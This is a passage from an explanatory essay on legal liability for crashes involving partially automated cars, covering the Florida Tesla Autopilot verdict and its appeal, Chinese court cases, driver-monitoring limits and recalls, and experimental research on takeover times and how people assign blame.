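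The claim about warnings depended on how to describe the danger. A manufacturer does not have to warn people about an obvious risk, and Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows to watch the road. Bloom answered that the relevant risk was trusting Autopilot to prevent a collision, which was less obvious. The name suggested a more capable system, and a Tesla commercial had told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, but the test is what a reasonable person would have understood. In Tesla's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself and about 93% did not, which gives both sides some support.

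The messages on the car's screen told drivers to hold the wheel and pay attention. Bloom considered these instructions rather than warnings, because they did not mention what could happen if drivers failed to do so. The owner's manual did mention injury and death, but McGee had never read it, which in Florida normally defeats a claim about inadequate warnings. The plaintiffs said the manual, which Tesla supplied on the car's touchscreen, was too hard to find, and Bloom left that question to the jury.

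### Why McGee's admissions did not free Tesla

Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator and holding the wheel, and he knew about the stop sign because he had stopped there dozens of times. Other drivers run the same sign without Autopilot. Both of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in any car. Tesla argued that Autopilot at most gave him an opportunity to be careless, and that the law does not make a manufacturer pay for that.

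Bloom rejected this because an injury can have more than one legal cause. Each must be a substantial factor, but not necessarily the main one. McGee's admissions show that he breached his own duty, but not whether Autopilot's design made the breach more likely. The plaintiffs argued that it did, by encouraging drivers to rely on a system that barely monitored them. If his carelessness was a foreseeable result of the design, it could not relieve Tesla of responsibility. Hand likewise divided the loss in *Carroll Towing*, even though the bargee should have been on board.

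It is harder to say whether the design contributed to the crash. Cummings admitted that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. It seems plausible that he would have been more reluctant to bend down at 62 mph on a dark road if he had to steer the car himself. But drivers also reached for dropped phones long before cars could steer themselves. The plaintiffs only had to persuade the jury that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor, and on this evidence a reasonable jury could have decided either way.

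Tesla is right that almost any safety feature will tempt some people to take more risks. But if that were enough to excuse Tesla, it would excuse any manufacturer, no matter how much misuse the company had recorded or how little it would have cost to stop.

### How the percentages became dollars

In August 2025 the jury valued the harm at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million of this was for the pain and suffering of Benavides's parents and $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla owed only its 33% share:

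| | Full damages | Tesla's share (33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |

McGee's share came to $86.4 million. Florida law generally makes each wrongdoer pay only for its own percentage of the fault, so the plaintiffs could not collect that money from Tesla, and they had already settled with McGee. Few drivers have $86 million, so victims bear more of the loss when a jury assigns more of the fault to the driver.

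The split would have mattered even more if McGee had been the one injured, because in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would have recovered nothing. A manufacturer can therefore owe tens of millions of dollars or nothing for the same defect, depending on whether the victim was the driver or someone else. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver.

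The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla alone must pay this amount, which brings its total to about $243 million.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company was still urging the court to blame the driver's recklessness rather than any defect. The appeal was still pending at the start of December 2026.

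Tesla's supporters are mostly worried about future products. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, observes that the plaintiffs think Tesla's car needed geofencing, cameras and more sensitive brakes only because it had Autopilot. Tesla might therefore have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance, even though such features could save thousands of lives. The Chamber calls this an "innovation tax". It also warns that jurors will judge a 2019 car by what has since become common, and the drawbridge experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski suggests that this worry is justified.

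The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on 9 July. They want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, or at least to reduce the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. They mainly argue that excessive punitive damages hold back innovation that benefits society, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026). A bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems had died in a Florida Senate committee in March.

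Holding manufacturers liable does discourage innovation, but freeing them from liability whenever a driver was reckless would also distort their incentives. They would have little financial reason to fix a lockout that a driver could evade 23 times. The verdict also depends less on hindsight than the Chamber suggests. In 2017, two years before the crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. Tesla did not respond to the board, though it says that the federal road safety regulator later rejected the advice.

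The plaintiffs answered in September. They argued that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). This modest claim suits an appeal, because appeals judges ask whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict and do not decide the facts afresh. The plaintiffs can also say that Benavides never agreed to any of this, since she had not bought the car, could not have read its manual and had no way to supervise it.

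Before the trial, the law professor Cassandra Burke Robertson made a broader case for shared liability in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024). Carmakers say that the driver is always fully responsible because Level 2 systems require constant supervision. Robertson thinks they are probably wrong about the law and also wrong about what is fair. Companies market these systems in ways that win drivers' trust, and when that trust is misplaced, a driver cannot always retake control in time. She argues that because the human and the machine share the driving, the human should not bear all the liability. The verdict fits her account, but McGee is a difficult example for it because he spent the 11 seconds in which he could have seen the junction looking for his phone.

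### The $200 million

The punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned on appeal than the finding that Tesla was partly at fault. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, and its supreme court has required a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter.

Tesla relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida case about a driver who died when his Model 3 went under a truck crossing the road. He had activated Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. Kuntz (2025), writing for the state appeals court, held that the driver's estate could not ask a jury for punitive damages. According to the Chamber's summary of the decision, Autopilot was state of the art, complied with industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts usually follow state appeals courts on state law. The plaintiffs' best way to distinguish their case from *Banner* may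 be the 23 strikeouts, since Tesla's records showed that McGee himself was misusing the system.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weaker because punitive damages depend on how bad the defendant's own conduct was, and a company with a third of the fault for a crash could still have behaved outrageously.

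The $200 million in punitive damages may be too high even if Tesla deserved some punishment. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and the parties disagree about which compensatory figure to use. Bloom used the full $129 million, which sets the cap at $387 million. The Chamber would use Tesla's share of $42.57 million, which would lower the cap to $127.7 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. It argues that under Bloom's method, a company 1% at fault for $1 million of harm would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages.

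The Chamber also cites a tobacco case, *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, in which Florida's supreme court compared a $16 million punitive award with the company's $150,000 share of the damages. But the award was 53 times even the full damages of $300,000, so the choice of figure made little difference to the outcome.

### Drivers who faced criminal charges

Prosecutors have also charged drivers who used Autopilot. In December 2019, eight months after the Key Largo crash, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in another car. Riad was charged with vehicular manslaughter, pleaded no contest and received probation. His failure resembled McGee's, but a criminal court had no way to assign a third of the fault to Tesla. It could consider the car's design only in deciding whether he was guilty and how severely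 to punish him.

The alleged fault is different in a case from Katy, Texas, where a Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter in 2026. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. If that is correct, the driver was controlling the car's speed directly, and a better system for checking attention might have made no difference.

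McGee's case falls between these two. He pressed the pedal no more than 20% of the way, which was enough to override the speed limit but not to switch Autopilot off. He was therefore controlling the car's speed himself, but was only supposed to supervise its steering.

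## Driver monitoring: enforcing attention before a crash

In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court chose the conviction of a driver who had hurt nobody as a model for lower courts. In September 2025 a drunk man surnamed Wang switched on his car's Level 2 system, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. A device on the steering wheel imitated the grip of a hand, so the car kept driving as if someone were supervising it. It drove for 20 minutes with the driver's seat empty, according to GMT8 Press' *Man sentenced for driving under the influence of alcohol*. It then stopped near his destination, blocking the road, and passers-by called the police.

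A court in Zhejiang province sentenced Wang to one month and 15 days of detention for dangerous driving and fined him 4,000 yuan, or about $580, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). AFP's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court published the decision as a guiding case, which lower courts are to consult in similar cases. Under the decision, a person who switches on an assistance system remains the driver and must make sure the car is driven safely, even when sitting in the passenger seat.

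A negligence claim against Wang would have failed for lack of damage. Criminal law can punish him for the risk alone, so it can enforce a supervisor's duty before anyone is injured. But his failure to supervise was not enough by itself to make him guilty of a crime. His blood contained 114.5 mg of alcohol per 100 ml, and in China driving with 80 mg or more is a crime whether or not it causes harm. If he had been sober, prosecutors would probably have needed a different charge. The court had to decide whether a man asleep in the passenger seat was driving.

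The police also found Wang only because his car blocked a road. If it had parked outside his home, nobody would have known. Only the car can register most lapses, so enforcement depends on what its sensors can detect.

### What the sensors miss

Cars on sale cannot detect what a driver is thinking, so they can only infer attention from the driver's hands or eyes (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*).

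The cheapest method is a torque sensor, which detects whether somebody is turning the steering wheel slightly. It wrongly warns drivers who hold the wheel still on a straight road, while a knee or a weight hung on the rim can prevent the warning. In older Teslas, an orange or a ball jammed into the wheel could also do this, according to InsideEVs. Some cars instead have touch sensors in the rim, which detect a hand even if it isn't moving. Neither kind of sensor detects where the driver is looking, so George McGee's car in Florida did not detect that he was searching for his phone.

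Cameras that track the head or eyes come closer to measuring attention. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman notes that drivers can fool these too, by wearing sunglasses or by holding a phone above the steering wheel so that they seem to be watching the road. A driver whose eyes are on the road may also not be paying attention to it. A camera could have detected Rafaela Vasquez looking down in Tempe, but it probably would not have detected a lapse in attention if she had been daydreaming with her eyes on the road.

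When a car detects a lapse in attention, it usually starts with a mild warning, because a sudden alarm could startle the driver into swerving. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied, the first warning was silent, a small grey icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive. The silent stage could last 15 seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel a quarter of a mile.

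### What drivers learn from the warnings

Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave this model to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The volunteers drove it as their own car for a month while cameras recorded their faces, their hands and the road. They covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

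| Week | Warnings that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The volunteers had mostly learned how long they could ignore the car before it did something unpleasant, even though the warnings worked very well judged by the last two columns. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the warnings in the first week and 43% in the fourth. As the month went on, they also looked away from the road and did other things more often around the warnings. Most stopped a warning by nudging the wheel, and in 126 cases they used a knee or another part of the body. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that people who are trained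 to think that attention means nudging the wheel will do that.

It is less clear whether the drivers became more dangerous. Their lapses were more frequent, but the warnings were shorter, and long lapses are riskier. The study had no comparison group without warnings, and such a group might have relaxed even more. The study was also small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts may largely reflect one person's learning.

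A second IIHS study followed 29 volunteers who drove a Volvo with a similar system, again for about a month. They ate, groomed themselves and handled electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, and the last group had improved attention reminders. Unlike the earlier groups, this one did not become more distracted in the second half of the month, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had also started to recruit people who drove more on highways, so they couldn't tell what difference the new reminders made.

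Both studies measured distraction rather than crashes. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on news reports of 4,669 crashes in which driver assistance was on. Where the reports gave information on human causes, distraction featured in 28.7% of these crashes, compared with 9.8% of crashes of other vehicles. This fits the idea that drivers relax too much, but journalists may be more interested in a distracted driver when the car was steering itself.

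Besides policing the driver, carmakers can design the system to keep her involved. Some cars let the driver adjust the steering without switching the system off. In a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose cars allow this were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. The survey didn't observe how owners actually drove, and more careful people may choose such cars. Still, it is plausible that a driver learns to leave the wheel alone if every touch turns the system off and she has to restart it.

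### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot after Teslas using it drove into emergency vehicles at the roadside. Most of the drivers seemed to have satisfied the car's attention monitoring. NHTSA found that nine of eleven cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before the collision, and four of these gave none at all after the driver last switched Autopilot on.

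The agency then reviewed 956 reported crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) counts 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, killing 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
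| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Many of these drivers had more time than Vasquez. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked only in the last second or not at all.

The agency looked only at crashes, so its figures don't show how often supervisors saw a hazard and prevented a crash, or whether Autopilot makes crashes more common. The crashes Tesla learns about automatically are mostly those that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of the crashes reported to American police set off an airbag. But the agency's criticism of the monitoring doesn't depend on a crash rate. People who met Tesla's test for attention drove into things that had been visible for five or ten seconds, so the test was not measuring attention.

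Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air software update, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its changes. Some models got larger warnings, placed closer to the driver's line of sight. The car checked attention more strictly just after the driver turned Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who forced Autopilot to shut down three or five times, depending on the car's equipment, lost it for a week. The update did not confine Autopilot to highways, a precaution the plaintiffs in the Florida case said Tesla should have taken.

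Four months later the agency opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It had already identified 20 crashes of updated cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little, since no recall would have prevented every one. More worryingly, when testers at the agency's test centre covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The update also included an optional setting to make it more obvious when the car had stopped steering, but owners had to find it in a menu and could switch it off while driving.

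Fatal crashes have continued. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more, based on federal filings. FSD, or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a more capable Tesla system that still requires constant supervision. The public versions of the filings are redacted, and knowing that a system was on isn't enough to tell whether the driver was watching or what caused the crash.

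Better driver monitoring would also not help a supervisor who is watching the road but doesn't know that her car's cameras are failing to detect hazards. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated a separate investigation into nine crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). The cameras on these cars were not detecting hazards, and the software was slow to alert the drivers.

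### Rules in Europe and China

Since 7 July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union must have a distraction warning, whether or not it can steer itself. According to Centrum.cz's *Nová auta v EU dostala dalšího hlídače*, the car must warn a driver whose eyes have stayed in a defined area away from the road for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The warning must be visible and include a sound or a vibration. The driver can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

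The Tempe crash illustrates what such a warning can achieve. Vasquez looked down for the last time six seconds before the impact. A warning after 3.5 seconds would have left her 2.5 seconds, or about 160 feet at her speed. A full stop takes about 70 feet, so she would have had about 1.4 seconds to look up, understand what was happening and start braking hard. That might have been just enough to avoid hitting Herzberg, and even a slower reaction would have reduced the force of the impact.

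The same rule would be less effective against a driver who looks up every three seconds. The Tesla volunteers learned their car's timing within a month, and there is no reason to expect European drivers to take longer.

United Nations Regulation 171 goes further for partially automated cars, requiring them to check that the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings if not. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. The regulation has been in force since September 2024 and applies in the EU and many other countries, though not in the United States.

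China has tightened its rules since a crash in March 2025 killed three students and raised doubts about how carmakers advertised their systems. In February 2026, the industry ministry released draft mandatory safety standards for automated driving, which are due to take effect in July 2027, according to Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). The standards cover Levels 3 and 4, so they would not have applied to Wang's Level 2 car.

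### Who else sees the data

A camera pointed at the driver's face can record much more than a lapse of attention, so the EU's rule forbids the warning system from identifying the driver from biometric data. It may keep only the data it needs and must process them within a closed system. Critics object that no independent body checks whether carmakers comply, according to Lenta.ru's *Новые требования ЕС привели к слежке за каждым водителем в машине* (2026). The article also repeats a third-hand claim that Volvo has admitted to processing such data on outside servers. The general worry about how carmakers handle driver data has a basis. The article also reports that General Motors, Hyundai and Kia sold data on driving habits to brokers, who passed them to insurers that used them to raise premiums.

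Higher premiums for careless supervisors may help enforcement, because they restore some of the deterrence that insurance otherwise removes. But many warnings are mistaken. About half of those in the Tesla study came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, and reviewers of the new European systems complain that blinking or turning the head can set off a drowsiness warning. A driver should not pay more because a sensor misread her, especially if she never agreed to share the data and cannot contest it.

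But deleting everything would destroy useful evidence. The plaintiffs in Florida could show that McGee had misused Autopilot for months only because Tesla had kept a record, and a driver who was watching the road may need the same kind of record to prove it. A reasonable compromise is for the car to process the images on board, discard them and store only the number and dates of serious warnings, which is enough to suspend a persistent offender. NHTSA requested similar data from Tesla in 2024, asking for the dates of every strike and suspension for each car, but it also wanted the car's identification number.

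### Should the car have to stop?

Koopman argues that a company that relies on a human supervisor has to manage that person's attention. A driver who has stopped paying attention may need tens of seconds to understand the situation, and a drive can turn fatal within a few seconds. When a crash is blamed on inattention, he would therefore ask whether the monitoring system detected the lapse and, if so, whether the car drove more cautiously and eventually stopped somewhere safe. He argues that blaming the driver does nothing to prevent the next crash, though he accepts that no design can prevent all misuse.

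The Hand formula supports him up to a point. A car with partial automation already has brakes and at least one sensor that monitors the driver, so making it slow down when she doesn't respond costs the maker little. The larger burden may fall on other people, because a stationary car can be a hazard. In China, a drunk driver named Duan switched on driver assistance and fell asleep on a highway. His car travelled more than 100 kilometres before stopping in a traffic lane. Two vehicles then had a rear-end collision that injured several people (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Duan received the same detention and fine as Wang, who had injured nobody, but Duan also had to pay compensation.

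Despite that crash, a car should still stop when its driver is asleep, but it should do so more safely. A car that can change lanes by itself could pull over onto the hard shoulder. A simpler one can slow down gradually with its hazard lights on and call for help, as some models already do. False alarms are another reason for caution. In the Tesla study, eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the driver's hands began with a hand already on the wheel. A car should therefore not stop because of a torque sensor reading alone, and the driver should be able to cancel the stop at any moment by taking over.

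The state can punish drunk drivers and still require their cars to limit the damage. Carmakers could also object that a guaranteed stop would encourage more people to rely on driver assistance when drunk, but people already do so in cars with weak monitoring. Another Chinese driver, Qiu, set off for home drunk, mistakenly believing that driver assistance would make the journey safe. He fell asleep on an expressway, and the car stopped after getting no response, according to Internet Info Agency. He was still prosecuted.

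A court should judge the duty by what a reasonable monitoring system available when the company sold the car would have detected, not by whether that particular car detected the lapse. Otherwise, a maker could reduce its liability by fitting a worse sensor, or by recording drivers and never checking the video, as Uber did. By that standard, a maker has little excuse today for relying on steering-wheel torque alone.

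Suspending the system for a week is easier to justify than stopping the car. It doesn't leave anyone in a stationary car on a highway, and a driver who loses the system by mistake only has to steer for herself. It is probably the most useful sanction for people like McGee, who repeatedly ignored warnings. It would have done nothing about Wang, because the false hand on his steering wheel kept the car from registering a lapse. To catch him, the car needed to detect that the driver's seat was empty.

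## Experiments on what supervising drivers can do and how they are blamed

A camera can check whether a driver is watching the road, but watching helps only if she can take control in time. Researchers have mostly studied takeovers at Level 3, where the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. They measure takeover time, the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate action. They commonly count an action as deliberate if the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

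### How long drivers need

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over control. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and more than 600 in 19.79. Within a study, a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest, so a car that gives drivers only the average takeover time will leave some without enough.

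In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had roughly 2.6 seconds after the curve to start braking and still stop in time. The average driver in these studies would have braked slightly too late to stop, but early enough to slow down. The comparison is rough because many participants were reading or talking when the signal came. An attentive operator would already have been watching the road, but would have had to notice the danger without a signal.

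Other tasks slow drivers down, but sometimes by less than the traffic does. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation raised these averages only to 2.76 and 3.66. Reading may slow drivers more because, unlike a conversation, it occupies the eyes. Li and colleagues found averages of 3.61 seconds for young drivers who were reading and 4.33 for older ones, although their situation was less urgent, which also slows people down. The type of signal matters too. In a study by Yoon and colleagues, drivers who were watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a purely visual request and 1.88 when the car added a vibration.

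Handover times vary more when nothing is about to go wrong. Claims Journal (2017) describes an experiment in which Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. Handovers took from 2 to 26 seconds, according to Popular Science's *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars*. Some of the slow drivers probably took their time because they could, so 26 seconds doesn't show how long they would have needed in an emergency.

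### Quick responses and good ones

Drivers respond faster when they have less time, but they don't necessarily drive better. Wu and colleagues gave drivers between 3 and 15 seconds before the car reached the limit of what it could handle. With 3 seconds, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average to respond, which left less than a second for the manoeuvre, while with 11 seconds they took 3.47 and had more than seven seconds left. Liang and colleagues note that drivers under severe time pressure tend to overreact, for example by braking or steering too hard.

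Many experimenters give drivers 7 seconds to take over after a request, but some of them doubt that this is long enough for drivers to understand the situation. Using the studies that recommend a specific time, Liang and colleagues calculate that drivers should have an average of 6 seconds on top of the 2.65 seconds they need to respond. More time is not always better, because drivers may ignore a request as a false alarm if it comes long before they can see a reason for it.

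*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* times the two stages separately in 540 simulated takeovers. Drivers pressed the takeover button 3.12 seconds after the request on average, and all of them did so within 5.55 seconds. They then needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the car, and the slowest needed 21.2. In court, a car's log might show that the driver pressed the button three seconds after the request, and a jury could easily conclude that she was in full control from that moment. On these figures, an average driver would not have regained control until about seven seconds after the request.

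Some cars give much less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars at the limits of their automated steering. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Hardly any driver who waited for those signals could have responded in time. A Level 2 driver is not supposed to wait for a signal, but then the maker can't claim that the signal is a meaningful safeguard.

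### Long drives and the limits of simulators

These experiments reveal little about the situation that worries safety experts most, a failure after hours of faultless driving. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, a takeover request came every 30 to 45 seconds, which left drivers no time to become complacent. Liang and colleagues explain that long passive monitoring can tire drivers mentally even when they aren't sleepy, and that this fatigue can turn into drowsiness. But they break down the takeover times they compile by age, task, traffic, urgency and type of signal, not by how long the car had driven without trouble.

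Koopman expects the delay to grow with the system's reliability. If a car stopped at only half of all stop signs, its driver would be ready to brake at each one. If it had stopped at 999 in a row, he doubts that any driver would be ready when it failed to stop at the thousandth. The example is hypothetical, but the reasoning is plausible and suggests that short experiments with frequent failures overestimate what supervisors can do.

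Other features of simulators could bias the results in either direction. Participants know that they can't be hurt, which may make them slower, but they also know that the experimenters have probably planned something, which may make them more alert. In reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, drivers took only 1.14 seconds on average to take over. But these drivers were presumably trained testers who were watching the road, so the figure doesn't prove that simulators make people slow.

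### When the car gives no warning

Supervisors at Level 2 often have to notice a failure by themselves. George, Suryana and colleagues tested this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) with 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 at Delft University of Technology. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower vehicles on a rural road with oncoming traffic. Once in each of eight automated runs, the car silently began to steer towards a motorcycle and would have hit it if the driver had not intervened.

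In four of the runs, the driver and the automation steered together, and each could feel or counteract the other's force on the wheel. In the other four, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. Drivers responded 1.33 standard deviations sooner when they shared the steering. The study detected the first response slightly differently in the two modes, which could account for part of this gap. But drivers who shared the steering also kept a larger safety margin from the motorcycle, measured as the seconds left before a collision at the closest point. This supports the IIHS survey's suggestion that drivers stay more involved in cars that let them adjust the steering without switching off the automation.

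Contrary to what George and colleagues expected, drivers tended to feel more in control on runs where they had reacted later. A driver who sincerely testifies that she felt in control may therefore have been slow to act. Feelings of responsibility also varied with the situation. One participant felt less responsible on a straight, monotonous stretch, while another felt responsible even when the automation was steering.

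George and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The drivers were young, could steer but not brake, and knew that the system might cause a collision. Each run lasted less than two minutes. All of this probably kept them more alert than a commuter on an empty motorway, so the experiment is better evidence about the two ways of steering than about how quickly ordinary supervisors react.

### Blaming a driver who could not react

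Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether the public makes allowances for these limits. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose partially automated car had driven well for a long time. When the car met a situation it couldn't handle, it signalled Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn didn't, and the car crashed.

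The stories differed only in what Robyn had been doing:

| Distraction | Chosen | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| None | Watching the car and the road | |
| Short | Looking for a podcast on the car's screen | Wondering what to have for dinner |
| Long | Reading news on the car's screen | Daydreaming about holiday plans |

Participants rated how aware Robyn was of the situation and whether Robyn could take control successfully. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the crash. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

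Participants understood that distraction makes a driver less capable. In the statistical model, distraction lowered their ratings of Robyn's awareness by 30.9 points, and lower awareness went with lower ability to take control. But they did not excuse Robyn for this. Distraction raised their ratings of Robyn's responsibility by 10.2 points, and participants who rated Robyn as less able to take control did not assign Robyn clearly less responsibility. Overall, participants assigned the manufacturer about 56 points less responsibility than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. Blame did not shift towards the manufacturer or the car when Robyn was more distracted or when the distraction was unintended.

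Beckers and colleagues regard this as a mismatch, because they think responsibility should fall when ability does. That principle is too simple when Robyn chose to read the news, because Robyn then caused the inability to react. It is reasonable to blame a driver more for reading than for watching the road. Their objection is much stronger when Robyn's mind had wandered, and strongest when Robyn was attentive and did everything a supervisor is supposed to do. The gap between driver and manufacturer did not clearly depend on distraction, so even the attentive Robyn seems to have received most of the blame.

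The finding that people treat a wandering mind like a chosen distraction is less certain than it sounds. The estimated difference was 4.4 points, but the 99% confidence interval extends to about 10. With roughly 50 people per story, the study could have missed a modest difference. The published wording also describes the long daydream as lasting "a few seconds", the same as the short distractions, which makes the comparison between short and long less clear.

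In their written explanations, many participants argued that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have known from the manual what it required. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, blamed Robyn less. Of the 250 people recruited, 201 had never or rarely driven a car with partial automation, and the stories did not mention how hard supervision is. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether people would judge differently if they were told how hard it is. Jurors would often hear this from an expert witness, so the results are a better guide to the opinions they might bring into court than to the verdict they would reach.

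### When the human and the machine both fail

In the stories about Robyn, the machine requested help. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) examined crashes in which the machine also made a mistake. In the first study, 786 Americans read about cars with a main driver and a second driver who had to correct the main driver's mistakes. Some cars had a human in one role and a machine in the other, while others had two humans or two machines. A pedestrian always died, either because neither driver swerved or because the second driver swerved when the main driver had been right to continue.

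The table gives average ratings from 0 to 100, combining how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death:

| What happened | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human supervises; neither swerves | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| Human drives, machine supervises; neither swerves | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine drives correctly, human swerves wrongly | 86.9 | 16.2 |
| Human drives correctly, machine swerves wrongly | 19.3 | 83.9 |

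People were therefore willing to blame a machine when it alone had made a mistake, but they blamed it less than the human when both had. In the car driven by two machines, the main driver scored 67.5 for blame after failing to swerve, and the second scored 68.5. When the other driver was human, a machine scored 10 to 15 points less for the same failure. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that machines are less competent does not explain the gap.

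A second study, with 779 people, found the same pattern when participants rated either the car or the company that made it. A third, with 973, did not find it in dilemmas where the driver had to hit either one pedestrian or five. So the effect may be limited to cases where one action was obviously right, but that includes crashes like the one on Card Sound Road.

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers when both drivers err, leaving manufacturers with too little incentive to improve their cars. They would therefore prefer national safety rules to regulation by lawsuit. The Florida verdict doesn't settle whether their prediction is right. The jury put 67% of the fault on George McGee, but he had bent down to look for a phone, so jurors could have reached that figure without any bias. They also ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, which is a substantial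 incentive if the award survives the appeal.

### Blame as defamation

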